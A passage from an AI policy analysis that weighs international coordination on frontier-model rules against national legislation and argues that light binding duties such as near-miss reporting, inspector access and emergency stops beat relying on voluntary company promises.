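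The proposal rates [-,-,-] for now because it is a call to negotiate and binds nobody. If governments agreed on common but non-binding rules with published outside reviews, those rules would rate [-,p,d], like the FATF's recommendations. Such rules could begin to address a weakness of every national rule, which is that each country can point to less careful developers abroad. They would not settle who could enter a laboratory or what would happen to a state that refused.

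A year is very little time to negotiate an agreement. Negotiators tried for more than six years to agree on checks for biological weapons and failed, and Guterres's term ends on 31 December. Governments might reach a narrower agreement sooner, such as a duty to warn one another about escaped models, because each would benefit from the warnings.

### Whether to keep commitments soft for now

Some arguments for waiting are good. Several dangerous abilities have no reliable tests yet, and a legislature that prescribes tests now may choose bad ones. Fathom co-founder Andrew Freedman argues in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that writing perfect rules and then freezing them won't work for a technology that changes faster than the law.

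A bad statute can also be worse than none. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged the Great American AI Act the best federal safety framework proposed up to that point, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it overrode so many state laws. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, similarly argues that a draft Anthropic circulated in October might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is today, and that passing a weak law could use up the political will for a stronger one.

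These are good reasons to reject particular bills but weaker reasons to rely on voluntary promises, because a law can leave its details open to change. Freedman himself supported the July FRONTIER Act, with competing verifiers in place of fixed rules. ARI would have its whole system expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. Waiting also produces less knowledge than its supporters hope, since companies hold most of the evidence. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly because he wanted better evidence, but he accepted in his veto message that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" (quoted in Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025).

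Bad rules are usually easier to reverse than catastrophes, although agencies seldom give up powers, and deaths that occur while a useful medical model waits for approval are permanent too. This argument for regulation is strongest for duties that would impose little burden if the danger turned out to be small, such as reporting near misses, giving inspectors access and allowing short emergency stops with court review. Detailed test methods would be more burdensome, so an agency could put them in guidance that it can change within weeks. If inspectors then found little to worry about, companies would have lost some time and money, and Congress could let the law expire.
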